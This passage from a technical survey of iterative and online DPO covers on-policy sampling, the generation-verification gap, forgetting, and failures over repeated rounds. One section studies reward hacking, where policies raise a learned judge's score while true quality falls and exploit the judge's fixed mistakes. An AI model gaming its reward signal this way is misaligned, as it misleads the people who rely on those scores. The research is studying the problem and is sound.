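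Their experiments started with an artificial task in which an "answer" was a sequence of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100. They then trained language models to write answers of a particular length, so that they could measure the true reward exactly:

| Task | What earns a high reward | Preference data | Benefit of fresh answers and a negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shortest possible answer | Similar to the reference model's answers | Clear |
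| Mode Length | A length close to the average of 203 | Similar to the reference model's answers | Little or none |
| Skew Length | The shortest possible answer | 95% cut short, 5% ordinary | Clear, with larger gaps between PPO runs |

Tajwar and colleagues varied how fresh the answers were by sampling between 64 and 256 at a time and training on 64 per update, so there were one to four updates between refreshes. Even this small delay slowed PPO when the reward favoured unusually short answers. Fresher samples also led to higher rewards with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on ordinary preference data from AlpacaFarm. Reusing samples was less harmful than training on stale ones, and PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one.

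A comparison of offline DPO with SFT on the chosen answers tested the effect of the negative gradient, which pushes down the probability of rejected answers. DPO did much better on Min Length and Skew Length but about the same on Mode Length. It also improved reward more for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. In the artificial task, adding an explicit penalty on rejected answers to SFT closed the gap with IPO, which suggests that the downward push was responsible for the gap.

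*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's loss into the part that raises chosen answers and the part that lowers rejected ones. Raising chosen answers mainly moved the model towards behaviour represented in the data, while lowering rejected ones affected behaviour outside the data, and only later in training. Lowering rejected answers may therefore help DPO generalise better than SFT, but offline data give the least control over the behaviour it affects.

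The two ingredients worked best together. On Min Length and Skew Length, on-policy DPO learned faster and reached better results than offline DPO, PPO and on-policy SFT. All the methods performed similarly on Mode Length. The advantage over PPO was measured on these simple tasks, and Tajwar and colleagues don't claim that it holds generally.

Tajwar and colleagues also found displacement in some experiments. With the Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, DPO lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected answers. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, it raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones. They attribute the difference to the larger model's capacity and to UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected answers being more distinct from each other. This fits Razin and colleagues' account, but the experiments changed both factors at once.

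### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain why the two ingredients help in similar ways by comparing two directions of the KL divergence between the current policy $p$ and the ideal policy $q$. SFT on good answers minimises the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is mode-covering because it heavily penalises the policy for giving low probability to any answer that $q$ favours. On-policy reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is mode-seeking. It penalises the policy for writing answers that are unlikely under $q$, so the penalty for settling on only some of the good answers is smaller.

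For a policy with a separate score for every answer, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes an answer's log-probability by the following amounts, apart from a constant shared by all answers:

$$\text{forward: }\;\eta\,\big(q-p\big),\qquad \text{reverse: }\;\eta\,p\left(\log\frac{q}{p}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

Suppose there are two equally good answers, one of which the policy already writes more often, and one bad answer. With $\eta=1$, a single step has these effects:

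| Answer | Current | Ideal | After a forward step | After a reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, fairly common | 30% | 45% | 41% | 49% |
| Good, rare | 10% | 45% | 17% | 14% |
| Bad | 60% | 10% | 43% | 37% |

The reverse step takes more probability away from the bad answer and moves most of it to the good answer that was already common. The forward step raises the probability of the rare good answer more. Both would eventually reach the ideal policy, but practitioners usually stop training long before then. Because the comparison uses the same step size for two different losses, it is better for illustrating this pattern than for measuring speed.

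Tajwar and colleagues class offline DPO as mode-seeking, although it does not minimise the reverse divergence. Their reason is that the probability it takes from rejected answers goes disproportionately to answers that are already likely. This is also called the squeezing effect. The effect speeds up learning if the most likely answer is good, and in the three-answer example it would favour C.

The factor $p$ in the reverse update also limits which answers on-policy training can learn. If the rare good answer started at 0.1% instead of 10%, a reverse step would raise its log-probability by only about 0.007, compared with 0.45 for a forward step. Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks avoid this problem because there is nearly always a slightly shorter answer to learn from, so the policy can reach very short ones gradually. Without such intermediate answers, a model may first need good answers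 from elsewhere, which would explain why Zephyr gained more from UltraFeedback's answers in the first round and more from its own in the second.

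## Experiments that isolate the effect of on-policy sampling

Coverage theory describes which mistakes fresh answers can correct, but it doesn't explain where the correction comes from. The reward model that labels those answers was often trained on the same pairs that offline DPO would use. In that case its labels add no new information about preferences, yet training on them still helps, as it did in Xiong and colleagues' experiment. Online learning has a clearer advantage in games or robotics, where every new attempt earns a true reward rather than an estimate from old data.

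Two projects held the preference data fixed to study why on-policy sampling helps. One, at Google DeepMind, attributed the benefit to when the samples are generated. The other, mostly at Carnegie Mellon and Cornell, concluded that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy.

### The same loss with and without fresh answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, simulated the whole process with T5, an older family of Google language models. They used four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and user votes from Chatbot Arena. Each experiment went as follows:

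1. An 11-billion-parameter model learned from the dataset's human choices and became the "golden" judge, which stood in for people from then on.
2. The golden judge relabelled every pair in the dataset.
3. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. For online training, a preference model of the same size learned from those pairs, then labelled the answers that the policy wrote at each update.
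5. The golden judge compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline.

Both kinds of training used the squared IPO loss:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target margin is 5. (The paper's main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but its appendix implies the form above, and only this form makes a larger $\beta$ a stronger restraint.)

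Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, which shows how much each method gains from the same amount of change. For both methods, the win rate first rose with divergence and then fell. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the offline runs covered many combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and training length, while the online runs used one. However, the comparison did not control for compute, and online training used much more of it.

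### Shuffling the online run's own data

In the most informative test, Tang and colleagues saved every prompt, answer and label from an online run in order. Offline training on the saved sequence reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, because the model started from the same weights and made the same updates. They then shuffled the sequence and trained again. Shuffling kept the coverage and labels the same and changed only when the model saw each example.

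Shuffling removed most of the benefit, and on most of the datasets the shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training. In a shuffled run, the first update may compare two answers that only the final policy would generate, and the last may correct a fault that training removed long before. Performance fell only when the order was substantially disturbed, which agrees with the refresh-interval experiments.

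The Chatbot Arena data were an exception, with the shuffled run coming much closer to online training. For that dataset, which responses the model trained on seemed to matter more than when it trained on them.

Better answers did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues had the finished online policy write both answers in every pair and the golden judge label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model, even after 20,000 updates. They then varied the source of the answers further:

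| Source of the two answers | Contrast between them | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Online policy after 4,000 updates, for both | Small | Barely better than the SFT model |
| Online policy after 800 and after 4,000 updates | Large | No clear improvement on the row above |
| SFT model, and online policy after 800 updates | Large | Clearly better |
| Original dataset, which the SFT model had learned to imitate | Ordinary | About as good, depending on the task |

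The only change that helped was taking at least one answer in each pair from the SFT model, where training starts. Such pairs are on-policy for the first few updates, so offline training can at least reproduce the opening stage of an online run. Without an SFT answer, stronger contrast and higher quality did not help. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* seems to conflict with this result, since it found that improving the chosen answers raised the win rate considerably. But its rejected answers could still be poor, whereas here both answers came from the finished policy, and neither contained the faults that the SFT model still had.

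### Better classifiers that write worse answers

Offline DPO and IPO train the policy to classify pairs, so a natural explanation for the gap is that the policy classifies less accurately than a separate preference model. Tang and colleagues found that the preference models labelled 70–90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The preference model was also more accurate than the policies on answers from the online run, although its accuracy fell as that run's policy moved away from the original data.

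However, classification accuracy did not predict the quality of the answers a policy wrote. Among the offline runs, policies that classified better did not write noticeably better answers. The online policies wrote the best answers, even though they classified the original pairs slightly worse than chance. Online training never uses a fixed set of pairs for long, so it does little to improve classification of any one set. The probability of the dataset's chosen answers also fell in every run (likelihood displacement), and it fell most in the offline runs.

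No policy could predict better than chance which of two of its own answers the golden judge would prefer. This is a bad sign for loops that use the implicit reward as a judge, though DICE's larger models were more accurate on pairs that the implicit reward had helped to select.

To check whether the contrastive loss was responsible, Tang and colleagues replaced it with SFT on the better answer in each pair. Online training still beat offline training except on the Chatbot Arena data, but shuffled online data now worked as well as the same data in its original order. Timing therefore seems to matter most when the loss also lowers the probability of answers. This removes a fault if the policy currently writes the answer, but otherwise it mainly shifts probability in unpredictable ways.

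Increasing the policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between offline and online training only slowly. It helped training on the shuffled data much more, removing most of that data's disadvantage on two of three tasks. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference in large models than in small ones. The size of these effects may not carry over to current models, because even the largest policy was a T5 model trained on short answers, and the evaluation used prompts from the training set.

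### When online and offline training should agree

Swamy and colleagues began with a proof that the gap should not exist. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the functions $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for the policies $\pi$ that the policy network can represent. Fitting a reward model to the pairs is then the same problem as fitting a policy to them directly, so the best reward model is $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the best offline policy. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus $H$, which rewards varied answers, then maximises

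$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+H(\pi)=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The maximum is $\hat\pi$ itself, so using a reward model yields the same policy as offline training. A similar theorem applies to DPO and RLHF with a reference model, provided the policy network can represent the exact solutions.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the two routes agree with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues show that they agree for any dataset, however small or narrow, as long as optimisation is perfect. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' coverage proof, which limits only the reward model's scores. Swamy and colleagues give the reward model and the implicit reward the same freedom, so both can make the same mistakes about unseen answers.

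The gap still appeared in practice when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same 92,900 pairs. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post and the reward model selected the best and worst. DPO then trained the policy on that pair with the same settings as the offline run. GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 posts, and each result is the average of three training runs.

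Online DPO beat offline DPO with the same number of updates. Its win rate was 10–12 points higher across different amounts of preference data. Following offline DPO with online DPO also worked better than making a second pass over the original pairs.

The name "online DPO" is misleading here, because the policy generated all its answers before training on any of them. Each experiment was in effect a single round of iterative DPO, so the results apply directly to that method, but they don't measure what sampling at every update would add.

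### Five explanations and their tests

Swamy and colleagues examined five possible explanations before proposing their own.

| Possible explanation | Test or argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers are valuable in themselves | The labels come from a model of the old pairs | No new information about preferences |
| Offline DPO keeps too loosely to the reference model | Both runs used the same restraint | The gap remained |
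| Extra answers make optimisation easier | The policy also answered prompts from the 117,000-example SFT dataset | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The SFT model wrote all the original pairs | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO model |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar answers better | Three kinds of reward model ranked new answers | True, but the cause was unclear |

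The paper's argument against freshly sampled answers is weaker than its experiments. The argument is that the best policy could in principle be calculated from a reward model without sampling. But this calculation would have to cover every possible answer, so sampling may still be indispensable in practice. Adding prompts tests the effect of having more answers rather than newer ones.

The experiment in which the SFT model wrote all the pairs even favours Tang and colleagues' explanation. Sampling new answers from the SFT model gave no clear advantage over offline DPO, which already used pairs from that model, but sampling from the updated policy did help. The difference was that the updated policy was newer than the model that wrote the original pairs.

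The most useful clue came from Swamy and colleagues' comparison of three reward models trained from the same starting point on the same data: an ordinary one that gave each answer a single score, one that computed its score from token log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out pairs, the ordinary reward model did best and the implicit reward worst. The order was the same when each model selected the best of many new summaries. Since the starting point and data were the same, the differences came from the form of the score.

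### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues explain this by a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a finished answer is simpler than producing one. For example, anyone can check a route through a maze by confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding the route requires knowing the right turn at every junction. If simpler functions take fewer examples to learn, a limited set of preference pairs may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good policy. Sampling and training against that judge then confines the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO has to search all policies.

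DPO can't easily take advantage of a simple reward, because its implicit reward consists of next-token probabilities. In the version with an entropy bonus and no reference model, the best policy scores the next token $a$ after a partial answer $s$ by

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\,\text{ beginning with }\,s,a}e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

which adds up every possible continuation. The reward $r$ may be simple, yet the policy must already account at the first token for everything that could follow. Going from policy to reward takes only a logarithm. Going the other way means solving a reinforcement-learning problem.

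Some evidence suggests that summaries are easier to judge than to write. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as reward models of its size, and larger ones brought no clear benefit. Swamy and colleagues also built two variants of the task in which judging should be as hard as writing.

In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. Summaries this short require almost no planning. In this setting, adding online DPO after offline DPO raised the win rate by at most about one point.

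The other variant replaced the judge's preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. Computing this score requires the human-written summary, and anyone who has that summary could copy it. Online DPO did not improve the score. The policy still had room to improve, since a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

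Both results match the prediction, but they are also consistent with other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A reward model cannot predict ROUGE-L accurately because it has no access to the human summary of a particular post. Training against an inaccurate reward model should fail whatever the reason for the usual gap. The offline pairs in the ROUGE-L experiment also came from the SFT model, so they were already on-policy at the start.

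The explanation also predicts that enough preference pairs would close the gap, because the writer would eventually learn from them everything the judge had learned. The gap instead held steady at 10–12 points, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to too little data.

### Training on a model's own answers and forgetting

Two projects in 2025 found that on-policy training also helps models keep more of their existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping existing abilities. As GRPO improved performance on the new task, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. SFT achieved similar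 gains only with substantial losses elsewhere, particularly in mathematics.

To find the cause, the experiment compared four methods on the chemistry task. The methods differed in the source of the answers and in whether the loss lowered the probability of bad answers.

| Source of answers | Learns only from correct answers | Also pushes incorrect answers down |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
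| Elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Training on the model's own answers therefore did more to prevent forgetting than lowering the probability of bad answers, at least on this task.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training finds the solution closest to the original model. Suppose that a model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 20%, 4% and 1%, and is otherwise wrong. Keeping only its correct answers changes these probabilities to 80%, 16% and 4%. The KL divergence from the original is then $\log 4$, or 1.4, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. Training the model to match an outside teacher who always writes the third answer would give the same accuracy, but with a divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6.

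They also found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On this evidence, on-policy sampling protects old skills because it keeps the model close to the original, and other ways of staying close should work too. The argument has a gap, because the proof concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, while the best predictor was the divergence in the opposite direction.

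*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the change in percentage points on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, where a negative loss is an improvement. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

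| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
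| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that omits GRPO's advantage calculation learned less but also forgot little. The source of the answers was therefore the most likely cause of the low forgetting.

In another experiment relevant to training in rounds, Chen and colleagues ran SFT on the model's own correct answers. Forgetting was severe when the initial model had written all the answers. When the latest model wrote new ones at the start of each epoch, it matched ordinary SFT on the new task with mild forgetting or none, so refreshing the answers once per round was enough to protect most old skills. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that delay did more harm when training models to reason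 more briefly. It compared continual resampling with seven passes of training on fixed data, and the fixed data shortened the reasoning only modestly and substantially reduced accuracy.

### Replications and a rebuttal in 2026

Later work mostly reproduced the difference in forgetting but questioned the explanations for it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) again trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than SFT but learned the task more slowly.

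The KL rule has held up less well. Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which distillation on the model's own answers and SFT moved the model almost equally far by another measure of distance. Yet the model kept 95% of its earlier performance after distillation and 83% after SFT.

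Other work suggests that forgetting depends on how closely the teacher matches the student. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from a Qwen model caused much less forgetting in a smaller Qwen model than in a Gemma model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible explanation using a simplified mathematical model. In that model, even when every example is correct, SFT also learns the examples' style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on older tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards all correct answers equally, so the reward doesn't favour any one style.

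Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, arguing that much of the reported forgetting came from aggressive settings. When they repeated the case in which Llama-3.1-8B had lost 38.5 points, SFT with a lower learning rate and batch size matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment, gentler settings kept 9.3 more points of earlier performance but lowered the new-task score by 1.0 point, or about one question on the 97-question test.

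Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model is given the example answer and guides the model's own attempts. It worked well over a wider range of settings than SFT, but it too could cause severe forgetting when they chose the settings only for performance on the new task.

Their result shows that off-policy training need not cause severe forgetting, although on-policy training was still less sensitive to poorly chosen settings. The result conflicts with earlier evidence. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for SFT on the initial model's answers, the model forgot less but never reached the same score on the new task, even after ten epochs. Shenfeld and colleagues searched many settings and still found a gap.

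On-policy training can also cause forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like Tang and colleagues' shuffling test. They saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used SFT to train new copies of the starting model on them, either in the original order or shuffled. Shuffling reduced forgetting in all six experiments and raised final accuracy in four. The models trained on shuffled answers also usually solved more problems within 64 attempts.

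The two shuffling tests use different loss functions and measure different things. Tang and colleagues' main test used pairs and lowered the probability of rejected answers, which works best on answers that the policy currently writes. SFT only raises the probability of good answers, which stay good no matter when the model sees them. Tang and colleagues' SFT-style test is consistent with this, since shuffling did no harm there either. Shen and colleagues also measured forgetting within the task being trained, whereas the 2025 projects measured performance drops on other tasks. Replaying old successes during reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting. Iterative DPO recipes that keep earlier rounds' pairs in the training data may gain some of the same protection.

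### Conflicts between the explanations and their predictions for iterative DPO

Tang et al. and Swamy et al. disagree about what causes the gap, but both explanations can be partly right. An easily learned judge can't be the whole explanation, because training on the shuffled dataset lost most of the benefit even though the dataset contained all of the preference model's labels. In the refresh-interval experiments, offline DPO also fell well short of online DPO, even though the same judge labelled the answers for both.

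Fresh answers explain only part of iterative DPO's advantage. Preference distillation recovered some of it without fresh answers, and resampling helped less when the implicit reward ranked the answers. A separate reward model seems to learn more from the original pairs, and using it to score fresh answers applies what it learned to the policy's current mistakes.

The claim that a broad enough dataset could replace fresh sampling conflicts more seriously with the shuffling test, at least for small models and contrastive losses. The explanations also lead to different predictions for iterative DPO:

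| Explanation | Prediction for iterative DPO | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The timing of samples matters | More frequent rounds help, but a short delay costs little | Refresh-interval experiments agree |
| Judging is easier to learn than writing | A separate reward model beats the implicit reward, and the gain shrinks for very short answers | Preference distillation and two-word summaries agree |
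| Coverage matters | A varied fixed dataset could replace later rounds | The shuffling test disagrees for small models, less so for large ones |
| On-policy updates stay close to the original model | Training in rounds preserves more old skills than training on other models' answers | SFT in rounds agrees |
| Gentle settings prevent forgetting | Offline DPO at a low learning rate preserves old skills equally well | SFT agrees in some experiments |

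The last two predictions are based on results from SFT and reinforcement learning, because none of the forgetting experiments tested iterative DPO. *RL's Razor* included a contrastive loss in its four-way comparison, but only with answers from other sources. Training with that loss on pairs written by the current model would test both predictions with little extra work. DPO already uses much lower learning rates than SFT, so the difference in forgetting between its offline and iterative versions may be small.

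## What goes wrong over repeated rounds

The loops described so far usually improve most in their first two rounds. After that, answers often keep getting longer, scores stall or fall, and the policy learns its judge's mistakes. Each round trains on answers that the previous round shaped, so a small fault can grow.

### Growing length

Most rankers score long answers slightly higher, and picking the best and worst of many answers magnifies this bias. If scores and lengths follow a normal distribution, UltraRM-13B's correlation of 0.19 with length makes the best of eight answers on average 0.54 standard deviations longer than the worst. For Dong and colleagues' own reward model, the difference is only 0.17 standard deviations. DPO makes the longer answers more likely, so the next round starts from a higher average length. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, answers more than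 doubled in length in two rounds.

Training a model on its own answers seems to make the growth in length worse. Shen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct once on UltraFeedback's answers and once on its own, with PairRM as the ranker both times. Its answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,623 characters after training on UltraFeedback's answers and 2,198 after training on its own. They suspect that the DPO loss is partly responsible, because it forces the model to separate two answers that are nearly alike and that the ranker can hardly tell apart. Stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length. SimPO produced much longer answers than the other losses, even though it normalises for length.

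The simplest remedy is to penalise length when ranking answers. Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points of reward per character, so an answer that was 1,000 characters longer needed one more point to rank equally. In the table, length is the average on Arena-Hard, most likely in tokens, and the last column is the average score on six tests of mathematics, knowledge, science, truthfulness and code.

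| Reward model | Length penalty | Length | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Six academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' own | No | 656 | 31.3% | 29.1 | 66.3 |
| Dong and colleagues' own | Yes | 382 | 38.1% | 22.1 | 66.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | No | 745 | 20.7% | 24.3 | 65.3 |

The two chat benchmarks give conflicting results on the penalty because only AlpacaEval corrects for length. Arena-Hard, as used here, did not, so the judge's preference for long answers counted in full. The UltraRM run supports this explanation. Its answers were the longest and it scored worst on AlpacaEval and the academic tests, yet it beat the concise model on Arena-Hard.

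Some of the concise model's loss on Arena-Hard may still reflect worse answers. The benchmark's requests are difficult, and a longer answer can include steps that a short one leaves out. The academic tests mostly need short answers, so they wouldn't reveal such a decline.

Where the length penalty is applied also matters. Chen and colleagues, who developed DICE, used Zephyr to compare a penalty in the ranking with one in the DPO loss. The penalty in the ranking, which accounted for most of DICE's gain, cut the average answer from 2,570 characters to 2,109, with a length-controlled win rate of 18.9%. The stronger of two penalties in the loss cut it to 2,030 characters, but the win rate was only 16.0%. Penalizing length in the ranking, before training on the pairs, therefore controlled length with less loss of quality.

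### Stalls and third-round declines

Chen and colleagues report two rounds of DICE in their main results and a third in an appendix. The table gives length-controlled win rates for DICE and for a self-judging baseline, in which the model scored its own answers with a judging prompt.

| Model and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
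| Llama-3-8B, judging prompt | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, judging prompt | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |

On Llama-3, DICE lost about three quarters of its gain in the third round, and the self-judging baseline finished the round below its starting point. Chen and colleagues suggest that repeated prompts may be the cause, since they used the same set in every round while other projects used new ones, but they didn't test this. DICE may also have declined because each round repeats the previous update, including its errors, though this can't explain why the self-judging baseline fell too.

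Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, blame declining performance on replacing the reference model every round. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with UltraRM-13B ranking the answers and 10% of the labels deliberately reversed. Ordinary iterative DPO performed best in the second round and did worse in the third. Once a faulty policy becomes the reference, the KL penalty no longer pulls the next policy away from the fault.

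Suppose the judge overrates a type of answer by 0.2 points and $\beta$ is 0.1. With a fixed reference, the error multiplies the odds of that type of answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7, however many rounds follow. If the reference is updated each round, the earlier formula gives a factor of $e^{6}$, or about 400, after three fully optimised rounds.

Fu and Xue's remedy is to build the reference by averaging the weights of all the policies so far. The method learns how much each policy should count, and a bonus for spreading the average across policies keeps it from relying on a single one. Without the bonus, the final model beat the SFT model's answers 63.0% of the time. The win rate rose to 68.4% with the best bonus setting and fell back to 64.8% when the bonus was too strong. Including early policies in the average restores some of the constraint that updating the reference removes. Keeping the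 SFT model as the reference might do the same without the extra computation, but the main comparison doesn't include such a run.

Another approach limits how much a wrong label can do. Chen and colleagues, the group behind the pessimism term described earlier, estimate a noise term for each pair. Working out the best value of this term shows that it limits the pair's weight in the gradient:

$$w=\min\big(\sigma(-\text{margin}),\,\lambda\big)$$

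In ordinary DPO, the weight approaches 1 when the model confidently ranks a pair opposite to its label, which often happens when the label is wrong. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.7 caps the weight at 0.7. Combined with pessimism and a length penalty, this cap raised the length-controlled win rate from 4.9% before training to 7.6%, compared with 6.3% for DPO. The experiment was offline, and with 805 prompts the lead over DPO is little more than one standard error.

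Training can also stall when the chosen and rejected answers become too similar. The gradient for one pair is the weight above times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers move closer together during self-rewarding training. The two gradients then cancel, and training stops changing the model. The paper keeps the answers different by drawing them from past and future versions of the model. *DRIFT* (2025) instead uses answers that real users were unhappy with as the rejected ones and samples new chosen answers from the current policy.

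This seems to contradict Shen and colleagues, who argue that similar answers make the gradient too large. Both claims could be partly right if the total gradient shrinks but superficial differences, such as length, make up more of what remains. A vanishing gradient alone would explain why a model stops improving but not why it gets worse, since a model that receives no updates doesn't change.

### Learning the judge's mistakes

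Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, means raising the judge's score without raising the quality it is supposed to measure. Selecting the highest-scoring of many answers encourages this. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then scores about 2.5 points above average, but only half of that lead comes from higher quality. If training later halves the standard deviation of quality and leaves the errors unchanged, error accounts for 80% of the lead.

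Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA measured this by using a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. They trained Llama-3 models either directly against this judge or against a second reward model trained on its labels. The win rates below compare each policy with the SFT model, as judged by that true judge.

| Training | Judge used in training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | True judge, in advance | 70.5% | 81.7% |
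| Online, reward-aware loss | True judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, reward-aware loss | Learned from the true judge's labels | 57.3% | 52.9% |

During training against the learned judge, its scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. Online training did worse than offline DPO in this case, which conflicts with the experiments in which fresh answers were still worthwhile with a judge trained on old pairs. The outcome evidently depends heavily on how good the learned judge is, and Sun and colleagues left how to train a better one to later work.

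These runs were online, but the same project also tested repeated rounds. With the true judge, the 70-billion-parameter model improved in all three rounds, whether the training within each round was online or offline. The online version's win rate on AlpacaEval's prompts rose from 85.5% after one round to 93.8% after three. Repeated rounds therefore need not cause a decline when the judge is accurate, at least over three rounds, though a human reader might disagree with the judge that defined success here.

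Most low-cost loops use a fixed judge, which makes the same mistakes in every round. Over several rounds the policy can learn to exploit these mistakes, but a second judge can reveal them. Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers corrects some of the mistakes that the policy has begun to exploit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using four rounds of PPO with a 410-million-parameter policy. In place of people, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts per round, and much smaller reward models learned from those labels.

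Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but some remained after the fourth in every setting, and for most methods the gains faded after the third. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. It takes more compute, since the four rounds together process 10,000 comparisons per pass instead of 4,000. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the most robust choice, because policies that carried over early over-optimisation often failed to recover. The closest equivalent in DPO is to restart from the initial model with all the pairs collected so far, as Xu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues do. The experiment used PPO and very small models, so its results may not fully apply to DPO or larger models.

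When a model judges its own answers, the judge changes along with the policy and needs no new labels. But if the model's weights encode a false claim, the model will tend to include it in its answers and accept it when judging them. Consistency checks like CREAM's can't detect such errors.

Shen and colleagues compared three judges of Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers. The length-controlled win rate was 21.0% when the model judged itself, 20.5% when Mixtral, a larger model, judged with the same prompt, and 23.9% with PairRM, a model trained to rank answers. Mixtral did no better than self-judging, so PairRM's advantage came from its training as a ranker, not merely from being a different model.

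### Fewer different answers

Raising the probability of favoured answers lowers the probability of the rest. The effect is clearest with sharpening under the log-probability reward that Fu and colleagues analyse. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the chance that all eight sampled answers are identical is close to zero at the start, about 1% after two rounds and about 90% after five. The loop skips prompts whose answers all tie, so it loses most of its training data as the model becomes certain, whether or not the favoured answer is right.

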